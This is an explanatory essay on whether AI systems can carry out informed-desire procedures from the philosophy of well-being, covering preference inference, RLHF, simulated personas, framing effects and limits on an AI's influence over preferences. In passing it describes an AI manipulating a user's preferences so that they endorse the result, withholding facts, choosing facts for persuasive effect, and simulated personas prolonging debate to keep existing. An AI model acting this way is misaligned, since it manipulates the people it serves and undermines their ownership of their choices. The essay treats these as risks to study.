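# Can AI carry out informed-desire procedures? Preference inference, simulated deliberation and assisted reflection

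## How information is supposed to correct a desire, and what a machine must do

On an informed-desire account of well-being, what is good for a person is what that person would want after taking in the relevant facts and reasoning about them without error. Philosophers developed this account from the simpler view that a person's good lies in getting what he or she wants. The difficulty with the simpler view is that people often want things only because they have the facts wrong, and getting those things does them little good. Informed-desire accounts still base a person's good on his or her own wants, but count only those the person would keep or form with better information. Henry Sidgwick set out a version in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton gave the best-known modern ones.

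For a long time the procedure was a thought experiment that nobody expected to run. Software that recommends, advises or acts for people has made it a practical matter. Such systems learn what people want largely from purchases, clicks and ratings, which reflect people's mistakes as well as their wants. To serve the wants without the mistakes, a developer needs some version of the philosophers' procedure that a computer can run. Someone then has to decide which facts to include, how to present them on a screen, and how much thinking is enough. Each decision makes it a little less clear whether the resulting desire belongs to the person or to whoever built the procedure.

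Suppose someone has been offered a well-paid job with a ninety-minute commute each way, and strongly wants to take it. Part of this desire rests on beliefs that the train usually runs on time, that people get used to commuting, and that the money will make weekends better. Another part doesn't seem to depend on consequences at all. They grew up with little money, and high salaries have attracted them ever since, even well beyond what they have any use for.

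### Rawls's deliberative rationality

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) ties a person's good to a rational plan of life. The person first rules out clearly worse plans by applying simple principles of choice: taking effective means to one's ends, preferring a plan that achieves everything another does and more, and preferring the plan more likely to succeed. This usually leaves several plans that the principles cannot rank. The person chooses among them by what Rawls calls deliberative rationality, which means imagining how life under each plan would go, with every relevant fact in view, and settling on the one that would do most for their more fundamental desires.

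Rawls takes the core of this from Sidgwick, who described a person's future good as what that person would now desire if the consequences of every course of action open to them were accurately foreseen and "adequately realized in imagination". Foreseeing the consequences and imagining them are separate demands. The applicant may forecast the hours exactly (three a day, fifteen a week) and still never have pictured waiting on the platform on a wet evening in February.

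The ideal requires a person to have accurate and complete knowledge of their situation and of each plan's consequences, to reason without error, and to have no misconceptions about what they really want. The plan they would adopt under these conditions is *objectively rational*, and it determines their real good. Hardly anyone ever meets these conditions. Someone who does the best a rational person can with the information available follows a *subjectively rational* plan, which may turn out badly through no fault of their own.

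Rawls's rule for when to stop applies to ordinary, limited deliberation. He writes that one should go on deliberating up to the point where the likely benefits of improving the plan are just worth the time and effort of reflection. He finds nothing irrational even in a dislike of deliberating, provided the person is prepared to accept the consequences. A designer who sets out to build "what Rawls described" must therefore choose between two quite different targets, the plan a person would choose with complete information and the plan they would choose after a sensible amount of deliberation.

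Facts and principles also don't fully settle a choice. Rawls holds that people must rely on direct self-knowledge to judge how much they want one thing compared with another. A formula such as "maximize expected satisfaction" does not help, because the person still has to say what would satisfy them and by how much. A machine has no such direct knowledge of anyone's desires, so it has to get their relative strength from another source.

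Rawls adds that people can criticize their desires by asking where they came from. A want may come from an overgeneralization or an accidental association, or it may be urgent because of an earlier period of severe deprivation, as may well be true of the applicant's strong desire for salary. Recognizing this can make a want fade, but it doesn't always. A want with an unfortunate history may still fit a rational plan and even improve it, in which case Rawls counts it as perfectly rational. He credits these remarks to Brandt, who developed them much further.

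### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Richard Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what a person rationally desires, and to define "rationally desires" so that it could in principle be tested. He called the test cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the name is misleading, because Brandt did not mean any school of therapy and took from therapeutic practice only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. In Brandt's definition, a person confronts a desire with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it could not survive.

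The information that is supposed to correct a desire is whatever is available and relevant. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare take "available" to cover all the information theoretically available to the person, which can include more than the person knows. Brandt counts information as relevant when it would affect the desire if it came to mind. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, notes that Brandt, like Rawls, distinguishes objectively from subjectively rational desires. An objectively rational desire takes account of all the available relevant information, and a subjectively rational one takes account of the beliefs that the person's present evidence supports.

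On Piper's reading, the ideally rational person is vividly and presently aware of every relevant piece of information, so background knowledge is not enough. A job applicant who knows how long the commute is but isn't thinking about it does not meet that standard.

Brandt's procedure uses repetition because he thought many desires are left over from childhood learning. Two things occur together and a link forms between them (contiguity conditioning), or a reaction to one thing spreads to others that resemble it (stimulus generalization). Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes the cure as training in discrimination, in which the person learns to tell the present case from the old one. A single reminder is unlikely to achieve that. In the applicant's case, a high salary became linked with safety when money really was short. The applicant would have to recall repeatedly, at moments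 when the salary is tempting, that the rent is paid and the savings are adequate, which might or might not weaken the link.

Brandt's definition does not specify a number of repetitions, but in a passage that Piper quotes, he says that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. This implies a natural stopping point, when another round would change nothing. It also implies that a desire is rational if somebody learned it so early and so firmly that no fact can shift it, which many readers find odd. Brandt accepted this implication, but Sennett thinks it is a serious mistake and gives the example of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers perfectly well.

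The procedure is called value-free because Brandt excluded everything except reflection on information. He ruled out the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, reward and punishment from outside, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Each of these could carry somebody's values into the result, and Brandt wanted only facts and logic to have an effect. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the procedure still favours analysis over feeling and spontaneity, though Piper regards this preference as harmless. The exclusions are hard for software to satisfy. A chatbot violates them if it praises the applicant's ambition, calls the commute "gruelling", or simply writes with the assurance of an expert.

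Peter Railton's 1986 version separates the actual person from a fully and vividly informed counterpart who makes no errors of reasoning. A person's good is what the counterpart would want the actual person to want. For example, the counterpart of a job applicant already knows how the commute feels after six months and has no use for a trial week, but would very much want the actual applicant, who doesn't know, to ask for one. The counterpart's advice has authority because it comes from the same person, with the same underlying makeup, so an AI system acting as the adviser would lack that source of authority.

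### Correcting the means and correcting the end

Information can change what somebody wants in two ways, which much discussion of "informed preferences" fails to distinguish. Suppose the applicant learns that the train is late two days in five. The job now looks worse because it will provide less of what the applicant wants, which is free evenings and some money to enjoy them with. This is *instrumental correction*, in which a change in beliefs changes the desire for a means but leaves the person's aims the same. Hardly anyone disputes that it happens. Stuart Rosenbaum, a critic whom Sennett cites, even claims that desires for means are simply beliefs that pursuing one thing will satisfy a genuine desire for another.

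*Intrinsic correction* is a change in what somebody wants for its own sake. Brandt's test for an intrinsic desire is whether it would persist if the person stopped thinking about the thing's probable consequences. The applicant's attraction to a large salary passes this test because it persists when the applicant forgets what the money might buy, so news about trains or house prices doesn't affect it. Brandt claimed that facts can still weaken such a desire by slowly undoing associations. David Hume would have denied that reason can play any part in this. In the passage that the MIT notes set against Brandt, Hume allows criticism of a desire only where it rests on a false supposition or chooses means insufficient for the end.

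Most machine versions attempt only instrumental correction, because measuring a mistake requires a fixed standard, and the person's basic aims provide one. If facts can change those aims too, a system has to predict how that particular person would respond to weeks of vivid exposure to the facts, or else put the person through it. So even a machine that did everything its designers asked would usually deliver less than Brandt meant by a rational desire. For example, it would correct the applicant's judgment about the commute but leave the old fear of poverty unchanged.

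### Informed preferences as a target for AI

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things with which designers could align an AI system. The system could follow a person's literal instructions, the intentions behind them, or revealed preferences, meaning the preferences shown by the person's behavior. It could also follow informed preferences, doing what the person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. The last two options are the person's objective interest or well-being, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel settles on principles that belong under values.

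The fourth option appeals to Gabriel because it avoids many errors due to ignorance and poor reasoning and may come closer to what people authentically want. But it needs a "corrective lens" over the preferences anybody can observe, so the approach is no longer strictly empirical. Records of the applicant's past jobs don't show what the applicant would have chosen with better information, so someone has to supply a theory to infer it. Gabriel also takes up Hume's point that full information and good instrumental reasoning are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or to others, so a system that served informed preferences might still need limits from another source.

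Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the problem into a notation that makes the lens visible. Let X stand for the features of the person and the situation, and U(D | X) for the utility of decision D given those features. D(X) is the choice the person actually makes. D∗(X) is the choice that maximizes utility, which these economists identify with the one the person would make with all the information feasibly accessible at the time, a full understanding of the context and careful thought. The error is the difference:

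ε(X) = D(X) − D∗(X)

They call D∗ the choice at "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from Rawls's account of moral judgment. But D∗ is probably closer to Rawls's subjectively rational plan, since they say that the standard does not require omniscience and that later events cannot turn a well-considered choice into a mistake.

To put invented numbers on it, let D be the longest one-way commute that the applicant would accept at this salary. The actual answer is 90 minutes. If the considered answer would be 60, then ε is 30 minutes. Familiar ways of dealing with people's choices amount, as Ludwig and colleagues show, to different assumptions about that number:

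- Economists who rely on revealed preference assume that ε is zero, or near enough to zero that nobody should interfere. Ninety minutes it is.
- Designers of nudges (small changes such as a new default option, which leave people free to choose otherwise) assume that ε has the same sign for everybody, or at least a known sign on average. A jobs website that pushed long commutes down its listings would help this applicant and do a disservice to somebody who treasures the train as the only quiet place to read.
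- Designers of traditional recommender systems, which offer people what similar people chose, assume that ε averages out to zero once the system has accounted for the features of person and choice. If similar people all underestimated the commute, the recommendation passes their mistake on.

None of these allows for errors that are real and differ from person to person. The savings plan Save More Tomorrow suggests how much people differ. Employees could talk with a financial consultant before joining the plan, which committed part of their future pay raises to retirement savings. Of 315 employees approached, 286 wanted the meeting. Among those who had it, 28 percent raised their contributions at once, 56 percent chose to start at the next raise, and 16 percent changed nothing. We can't infer anyone's ε from these figures, since nobody observed D∗, but they fit badly with the idea that the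 same push in the same direction suits everyone.

Ludwig and colleagues also hold that the person need not do the reflecting. The choice only has to approximate a considered one, and an algorithm could do some or much of the work. The philosophers' definitions don't rule this out. Rawls stresses that his criterion is hypothetical, and that a lucky person might live by exactly the right plan on impulse. But when nobody has done the reflecting, it is hard to know whether the machine's answer is right.

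### The tasks, and four ways of dividing them

Written out as work for a machine, the procedure has five parts.

The system, or its designer, must *select the facts*. There is no natural list of facts for the applicant's decision, though it might include punctuality, sleep, the chance of layoffs and what former employees say. Brandt's criterion of relevance is of limited use because knowing which facts would affect a desire already requires knowing a good deal about how the desire would respond.

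The way the facts are then presented also affects what people do. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of court summonses in New York City, where 47 percent of recipients had failed to appear. Researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place stood near the top, and failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points. This redesign helped people see what the form required of them, but a layout can also make facts easier to miss.

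Next the system must *work out or observe the change in desire*, either by calculating what the informed person would want or by informing the person and seeing what they then want. The procedure also needs a rule for *when to stop*, which could be Rawls's balance of costs and benefits, Brandt's point of no further change, or a check that the decision holds steady under new framings, as Ludwig and colleagues suggest. Finally the system should *record endorsement* by asking whether the person approves of the result after considering it carefully. Rawls gives a reason to treat that record with caution, which is that a person may follow a plan without regret and still have missed a much better one that never came up.

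In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical reward. A *reward function* is the rule that assigns the numbers. Researchers also use reward functions to model what a person wants, for example by adding points for salary and subtracting points for each minute on the train. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behavior. *RLHF*, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Developers train a second model to predict those judgments, then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Raters make their judgments on the spot, with whatever they happen to know. If the applicant prefers the answer that makes the job sound exciting, that preference goes into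 the training data even if it rests on ignorance of the job. A *persona* is a language model instructed to answer as a described or real individual, for instance as this applicant, based on an interview transcript.

Researchers have used these tools to try four versions of the procedure. In *debiasing inference*, a system estimates a person's reward function from their behavior while modeling their errors and removing the effect of those errors. This requires a *decision model*, an assumption about how wants and beliefs lead to choices. From the applicant's job history and an assumption about how people misjudge travelling time, the system would compute how much the applicant really minds the commute. In *hindsight simulation*, an evaluator sees simulated outcomes of a choice before judging it. The applicant would rate the offer after viewing a plausible sixth month in the job. In *simulated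 deliberation*, a persona of the applicant (or a group of personas) receives the information, argues it through and reports a revised view. In *assisted reflection*, an AI system asks questions and supplies facts, and the applicant revises their own view.

| Task | Debiasing inference | Hindsight simulation | Simulated deliberation | Assisted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select facts | Modeler decides which errors and gaps in knowledge to model | Designer chooses which outcomes to simulate | Designer writes the briefing | AI system proposes facts, and the person can ask for others |
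| Present them | To nobody | To a human or model evaluator | To the persona, as text | To the person, in conversation |
| Find the change in desire | Calculation | The evaluator's judgment | The persona's answers | The person's own answers |
| Stop | When the estimate settles | At the end of the simulated period | After a set number of rounds | When the person or the system ends the talk |
| Record endorsement | Only if someone asks the person | A rating of the simulated outcome | The persona's word, unless someone asks the person | The person's word |

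In assisted reflection, the adviser still influences the result by choosing what to tell the person. It nonetheless looks like the safest of the four procedures for anyone worried about ownership, since a real person does the revising and could in principle revise an intrinsic desire as well as a plan. Save More Tomorrow describes a consultant whose planning software most often recommended the largest contribution the rules allowed. The consultant had noticed that the average worker gave up and did nothing when shown such a figure. So the consultant first asked workers about their willingness to save, and recommended an increase of no more than 5 percent unless they volunteered to go higher. The workers' answers shaped the advice, and the outcome may well have suited them better than doing nothing, but the consultant chose the 5 percent limit. An AI system would be making the same kind of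 decision if it told the applicant about three drawbacks of the commute and withheld the other four because it judged that the applicant could not handle more.

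## Philosophical arguments about whether the procedure has one result

The adviser has to choose which of the job's drawbacks to describe first and how to describe them. If these choices affect the applicant's final view of the job, whoever makes them is partly choosing the result; otherwise, they are only a matter of convenience. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such choices affect the result, mostly without considering computers, and several of their arguments suggest that the classical procedure has no single result.

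A vague definition causes more trouble for a programmer than for a philosopher. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader imagines someone who wants to write a chess program and is told to make it play "good moves", meaning wise and highly informed ones. This advice is true but useless. A definition based on which board positions count as won is much better, because the programmer can approximate it even if no computer could search all the way to those positions. "What the applicant would want after ideal reflection" looks more like the useless advice.

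There is also no known right answer to check the output against. The philosopher David Enoch makes a comparison that helps explain why, which a reader quotes under *Against utilitarianism* (an outline of the literature by the writer gwern). Fresh batteries improve a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to change the batteries. On an informed-desire account, the outcome of the procedure makes something good for the person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, concludes that the procedure must therefore give a determinate verdict, at least in principle, because there is no other way to arrive at the person's good.

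### The same facts in different forms

Brandt wanted people to represent the facts to themselves in an ideally vivid way. In a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman objected that people can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on desire. The applicant could accurately represent the commute as three hours a day, as about 690 hours a year (nearly 29 full days), as a wet platform in February, or as a quiet seat and a novel. If the yearly total puts the applicant off and the quiet seat wins them back, the definition doesn't pick out a desire until somebody decides which representation is ideal.

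Experiments suggest that the worry is realistic. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when its results are described in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities are identical. Answers also depend on whether researchers ask people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

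Ludwig and colleagues' check for stability under new framings seems more workable than showing the person every representation and letting them settle. There are endlessly many representations, and the last one shown may have an advantage. To run the check, a developer could put the facts to the applicant in six different forms. If the decision stays the same across all six, the choice among them didn't matter; otherwise, the developer should report a range of results.

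Instrumental correction is also somewhat less vulnerable to this problem, because part of its result can be checked against the facts. Whatever pictures the applicant has seen, they should end up believing that the trip takes ninety minutes. But if one photograph weakens the applicant's intrinsic desire for a high salary and another revives it, no fact about salaries shows which photograph to trust.

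Choosing the facts raises a similar problem. Brandt counts information as relevant if it affects the desire, and expects it to affect the desire if it is relevant. Piper, in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, calls this circular and gives the example of a drinker who has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and craves oblivion as much as before. By Brandt's standard, the medical facts are irrelevant to that craving, however relevant they seem to anyone else. A developer who took the standard literally would build a system that picks facts by how strongly they change people's desires, as a system designed for persuasion would. A safer rule is to pick facts that bear on what the applicant already cares about. This works for instrumental correction, but when a desire doesn't depend on consequences, someone has to judge which facts ought to matter to it, and Brandt had hoped to keep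 such judgments out of the procedure.

### Desires that would fade and desires that will

To keep his test realistic, Brandt spoke of what repetition "would actually diminish". Piper replies, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that this wording fails to separate desires that would actually fade from desires that we can merely conceive of fading, because both are claims about what would happen in conditions that don't yet hold. For the test to be realistic, Brandt needed to write "will" and then wait to see what happened to each desire. He couldn't wait, because he also wanted to argue that benevolent desires are rational, which required him to say in advance which desires would survive.

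This inference seems too hasty. We can conceive of a wine glass bouncing off a stone floor, but we have good evidence that it would break. A prediction about somebody's desire could earn trust in the same way, if it came from a psychology that has done well on similar cases. Still, Piper has identified where a machine version needs evidence. Suppose developers instruct a persona of the applicant to go over its healthy savings forty times, and it then reports less interest in salary. To learn about the applicant and not just the persona, they need to know how well such personas have matched real people who did the same exercise. If the applicant does the exercise, nobody can start again with the facts in a different order, because by then the applicant has changed.

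This difficulty affects intrinsic correction only, since instrumental correction doesn't require a forecast of how an old association would fade.

### What full information would involve

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable because some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose the applicant's informed self has to compare life as a well-paid commuter with life as a village schoolteacher. If it lives the two lives in sequence, it arrives in the village with a commuter's memories, and so misses what the village is like for someone who never left. It could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but suddenly remembering a teacher's life alongside a commuter's may be very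 different from having lived it. Sobel adds that the experience might drive the informed self mad.

In Connie Rosati's version, as Shemmer summarizes it, the informed self would have to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, even though taking up one excludes the others. Don Loeb's objections were more practical. According to *Against utilitarianism*, he worried that learning enough could take lifetimes and that the verdict would change as new information came in. If we avoid this by restricting the facts to the science of the person's own day, what is good for someone depends on when they live.

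The usual reply is to demand less of the procedure. *Against utilitarianism* says Sobel's argument rests on the premise that the judge must never err, and points out that this demand would defeat any moral theory. Without the premise, a judge with incomplete information is acceptable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes a related distinction. A philosopher defining a person's good needs an answer for every case, but an AI system trying to find out what is good for someone needs only reasonable accuracy. This seems right for software. The dependence on the date that Loeb discusses is a problem for a definition, but a program can record the date with its result. An adviser that used the facts available in 2026 would meet Rawls's standard for a subjectively rational plan.

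The reply has a drawback. "Accurate enough" means close enough to the fully informed verdict, and if nobody can say what that verdict would be, nobody can measure how far the feasible one falls short. Later events can partly check an instrumental correction, such as one that depends on whether a train is late, but they can't settle whether the applicant should have cared less about money in the first place.

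Sobel also objected that there are too many voices, since the applicant's informed self at thirty may disagree with the informed self at sixty. The essay discusses this problem in connection with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if its preferences were extrapolated in certain ways. The essay adapts Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament as a possible answer for a single person. A computer simulates many versions of the person, which start at different times and develop along different paths, and some of these versions then vote and trade with one another. Each version lives only one life, so none of them needs amnesia.

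But the parliament needs rules. Suppose that 60 of a hundred simulated applicants mildly favor the job and 40 dread it. Under simple majority rule, the parliament chooses the job. If members can trade votes across issues, the 40 might well block it by conceding something that matters less to them. Both rules are reasonable, and the applicant chose neither. The essay concedes that no member could compare its own life with all the others, and that if most possible lives led to madness, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad". A reader adds that the members might prolong the debate to stay in existence. So the parliament does reach a single verdict, but that verdict depends largely on its designer's choices.

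### The informed self as adviser

Rosati also raised an objection about ownership. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The applicant might hear that a fully informed version of themselves favors the job, and answer that this informed version isn't really them. Rosati was unsure how far this objection goes. She allowed that the informed viewpoint could have authority as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person look for it.

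She also argued that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers by treating personal ideals as part of a person's motivations. A designer can act on this fairly easily by having the system ask about ideals. The applicant may wish to be someone who doesn't judge jobs by salary, and the system has to ask about that wish because a record of past jobs won't show it.

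Railton's account uses the informed self only as an adviser, which avoids the oddity of giving an uneducated laborer a mathematician's tastes. Shemmer asks what standard the adviser should follow. It isn't enough to ask what the informed self wants the actual person to want, because such wants may have nothing to do with that person's good, as when John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, which is what the theory is meant to define. Shemmer instead requires that the adviser be able to justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust.

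An informed self's advice not to drink the petrol in a gin glass gives the drinker a reason to follow it, because the drinker wants to stay alive and evidence about the liquid is available. Advice to want vanilla ice cream is different when the person has only ever eaten chocolate. Their informed self tasted both and came to prefer vanilla, but that experience gives the actual person no reason to want vanilla unless it serves something they already want. In a more disturbing example, a gay man's supposedly informed self has come to feel disgust at his desires and wants him to start changing them. This adviser claims to know that the man has felt the same delight and disgust before, in other circumstances, but nobody can check that claim.

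Shemmer regards the outcome as a problem for the theory, because it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. For a developer, it is closer to a specification under which a system may advise the applicant to turn the job down if it can explain the advice by aims the applicant already has, using evidence that someone the applicant trusts could inspect. This permits correction of instrumental desires but very little correction of intrinsic ones. In practice the rule is less restrictive than the ice cream example suggests. Most people already want to eat things they enjoy, so "try the vanilla" is advice about means. Shemmer objects that a desire theory becomes circular if it relies on a prior notion of pleasure, but this doesn't apply to an adviser that recommends a flavor, because the adviser isn't defining well-being.

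### Whether there is a rational agent inside

Some behavioral economists start with a person's actual choices rather than an imagined informed self, remove the effects of mistakes, and treat what remains as the person's real preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticize this "preference purification" because it assumes that each error-prone human contains a rational agent with coherent preferences, and that human psychology interferes with the agent's acting on them.

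They imagine a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when the fruit is, and then suppose that this customer has perfect attention, memory, reasoning and self-control. Someone with all these abilities could still want cake more when it is right in front of them. The effect of the display may not be a reasoning error, in which case removing the customer's errors would leave it in place.

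Ludwig and colleagues' formula for error subtracts the considered choice, D∗, so it makes sense only if there is exactly one such choice. Suppose that the applicant thinks equally carefully on two occasions, and would accept a commute of at most 60 minutes each way on a Sunday evening but at most 75 in the middle of a good working week. Neither answer contains a mistake. Their unreflective answer of 90 is then too high by either 30 minutes or 15, and no fact about the applicant determines which.

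A system could accept this and still be useful by reporting that a 90-minute commute is at least 15 minutes too long and leaving the rest to the applicant. If the job comes only with that commute, the advice is the same at every point in the range. The range matters more when an option falls inside it, such as a flat the applicant could rent 70 minutes from the office.

This objection also applies to instrumental correction, which measures mistakes against a person's aims, because those aims may also vary with the setting. Instrumental correction is best justified when the mistake is a false belief that someone can identify without looking at the choice, such as the belief that the train usually runs on time. Behavior may not reveal even stable preferences, but that is a separate problem with its own mathematical proofs.

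### Preferences that form during the conversation

On the constructive view, people put together many of their preferences while they are choosing, answering and using things, so there may be nothing finished for a system to discover. Kanwal and Tran write this into a model of a person talking with an AI system:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ∼ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b the person's beliefs, all at time t. The system's action is a, and m is the way it frames options and asks for input. The formula means that the next state of the world and the person's next preferences and beliefs all depend, with some randomness, on everything to the right of the bar. Asking the applicant how long a commute they would accept is part of m, so the question can change the θ it was supposed to measure.

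This makes reflective endorsement harder to use as evidence. Kanwal and Tran include it as a constraint, requiring that the person, looking back with their final preferences, not be too dissatisfied with how things went. But the system helped form those preferences, so a chatbot that talked the applicant into loving long train rides might easily meet the constraint.

They therefore add a limit on influence. At each step, a designer compares the preferences expected under the system with those expected under some baseline, and requires both the individual gaps and their sum to stay below chosen limits. To see how it works, take invented figures for the longest commute the applicant would accept, in minutes:

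| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Sum of gaps from the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI system | 85 | 70 | 60 | |
| With no adviser | 90 | 90 | 90 | 55 |
| With a human career adviser | 85 | 75 | 65 | 10 |

If the limit on the sum is 25, the system has far too much influence compared with no adviser but an acceptable amount compared with a human adviser. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination, and that alignment is underdetermined until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. They discuss a rule from Carroll and colleagues that avoids this decision by requiring a policy to be at least as good as inaction by the standard of every reward function. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule,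 so a cautious system would probably often do nothing.

The constructive view is probably truer of some wants than others. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, making a choice most often changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain. An applicant who has hated trains for twenty years probably does not hate them because of how a question was worded. One constraint on Kanwal and Tran's list, that the system should not be expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, has a fairly clear outside standard. It suits instrumental correction well, but it does not limit a system that changes someone's basic aims while telling them only the truth.

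### Choices that more information may not settle

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) makes the generous assumption that the AI is free of bias and draws the right conclusions from whatever relevant data exist. Villiger finds two kinds of decisions that would still lack a rational answer.

In a *hard choice*, as Ruth Chang uses the term, the best options are on a par. They are comparable and similar in value, but neither is better and they are not equal. Villiger's example is someone deciding between medicine, which represents helping others, and philosophy, which represents pursuing the truth. The person can't rank these options by learning more facts. They can drift into one, or commit to it by endorsing something about it. On Chang's view, that commitment creates a new reason to choose it.

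AI can help a person commit. A conversation may prompt them to find a reason, or a chatbot may produce a sentence that they recognize as a reason and adopt. Villiger accepts that the chatbot is the author of the decision when someone just asks ChatGPT which career is better and obeys. But if the person has weighed the text and endorsed a reason in it, Villiger considers the reason theirs, regardless of who or what wrote it. That seems reasonable, although a system that always supplies three reasons for medicine and one for philosophy will influence which reasons people adopt.

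Parity is especially hard to handle for systems that learn from behavior. Someone who commits to tennis over soccer will choose tennis again next time, as if they had always preferred it, while someone who drifts into tennis may play soccer next week, as if they were indifferent. A system that reports a preference in either case hides a decision that was the person's to make. As a remedy, Villiger suggests programming the system to flag possible parity when the values differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fit several explanations equally well. In such a case, an informed-desire procedure should report that it has no answer.

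*Transformative choices* are harder still. L. A. Paul argues that people can learn what some experiences are like, such as becoming a parent, only by having them, and that these experiences may also change what people value. It is difficult to predict how much one person would value such an experience from how much others valued it, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Converting another person's utility into one's own takes a formula such as u(mine) = a × u(theirs) + b. Finding a and b requires two outcomes whose utility is known on both scales, and Villiger doubts that such outcomes exist. Verbal ratings such as "rather liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand them differently.

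More personal data doesn't solve this. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a personalized predictor of patients' treatment preferences that would draw on their emails and social media posts. Villiger imagines using it to predict how someone would value being a parent. It might detect that the person watches many baby videos, but to predict anything from that it needs a generalization, for instance that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. The resulting prediction is about parenthood, but it comes from a reference class of similar people. A generalization drawn only from the person's own past would rely on their own values, but these don't yet include any about being a parent.

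A good forecast based on similar people is worth having, and Villiger's argument doesn't show otherwise. But even a perfect forecast, whatever its source, would not settle whether to become a parent. Suppose someone learns from it that they would be content as a parent, partly because they would stop valuing the evenings out they love today. They would still face the normative question of how much weight to give their present self and how much to give their future one. Villiger also considers letting people chat with a digital twin that has "become" a parent, and sees no reason why this would work better than talking to an actual parent who used to be much like them. The person can learn a good deal about the change from either conversation, but still has to decide how much it should count.

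## Mathematical limits on recovering preferences from behavior

Suppose none of these difficulties arises. The applicant has one stable set of wants, and a system has watched the applicant long enough to predict what they would do in any situation. The system still has to work out which choices express a want and which express a mistake. Several mathematical results show that a record of choices, however long, can't settle this question by itself. The results differ in what the record contains and in which extra assumptions would settle the question.

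### Any want fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function with scores between −1 and 1. p is a decision model (they call it a planner), which takes a reward function and returns a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias belongs to p. A pair is compatible with the observed behavior if

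p(R) = π

They also assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more watching would add nothing.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a decision model p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the decision model that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

So behavior alone rules out no reward function. The applicant may love money, hate it, or care only about the color of the office carpet, and for each of these wants, some way of deciding would have produced the same job history. The theorem also implies that if a decision model can produce the observed behavior, some reward function makes it do so. An analyst can therefore find wants that fit the job history whether they assume the applicant always chooses well or always chooses badly.

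Nobody believes in a decision model that ignores what the person wants, but we can't reject it based on the person's behavior, because it fits that behavior perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of Hume's point that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For instance, doubling every score doesn't change which action is best. Other ambiguities disappear if researchers can watch someone who always acts optimally in enough different environments. More environments don't necessarily help here, because the person may be making mistakes in all of them.

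The practical cost is *regret*, the difference between the best total reward a system could have achieved and what it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017). Writing Reg(π, R) for the regret of a system that follows policy π when the true reward function is R, they have

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the system does, under some reward function it is at least half as bad as the worst possible system. Suppose R is the reward function with the largest gap between the best and worst policies, and call that gap 100 points. If the system's policy falls 30 points short of the best under R, it falls 70 points short under −R, which reverses the ranking of policies. The two shortfalls always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more, and the system can't tell from behavior whether the person has R or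 −R. This is a worst case for a system that assumes nothing about how people decide, and it doesn't estimate how badly a system with sensible assumptions would do.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When too many explanations fit the data, scientists usually favor the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three very simple pairs that fit any policy. Applied to the applicant's acceptance of the job, the pairs look like this:

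| Pair | What the applicant wants | How the applicant decides |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing, since every action scores 0 | Accepts the job regardless of the scores |
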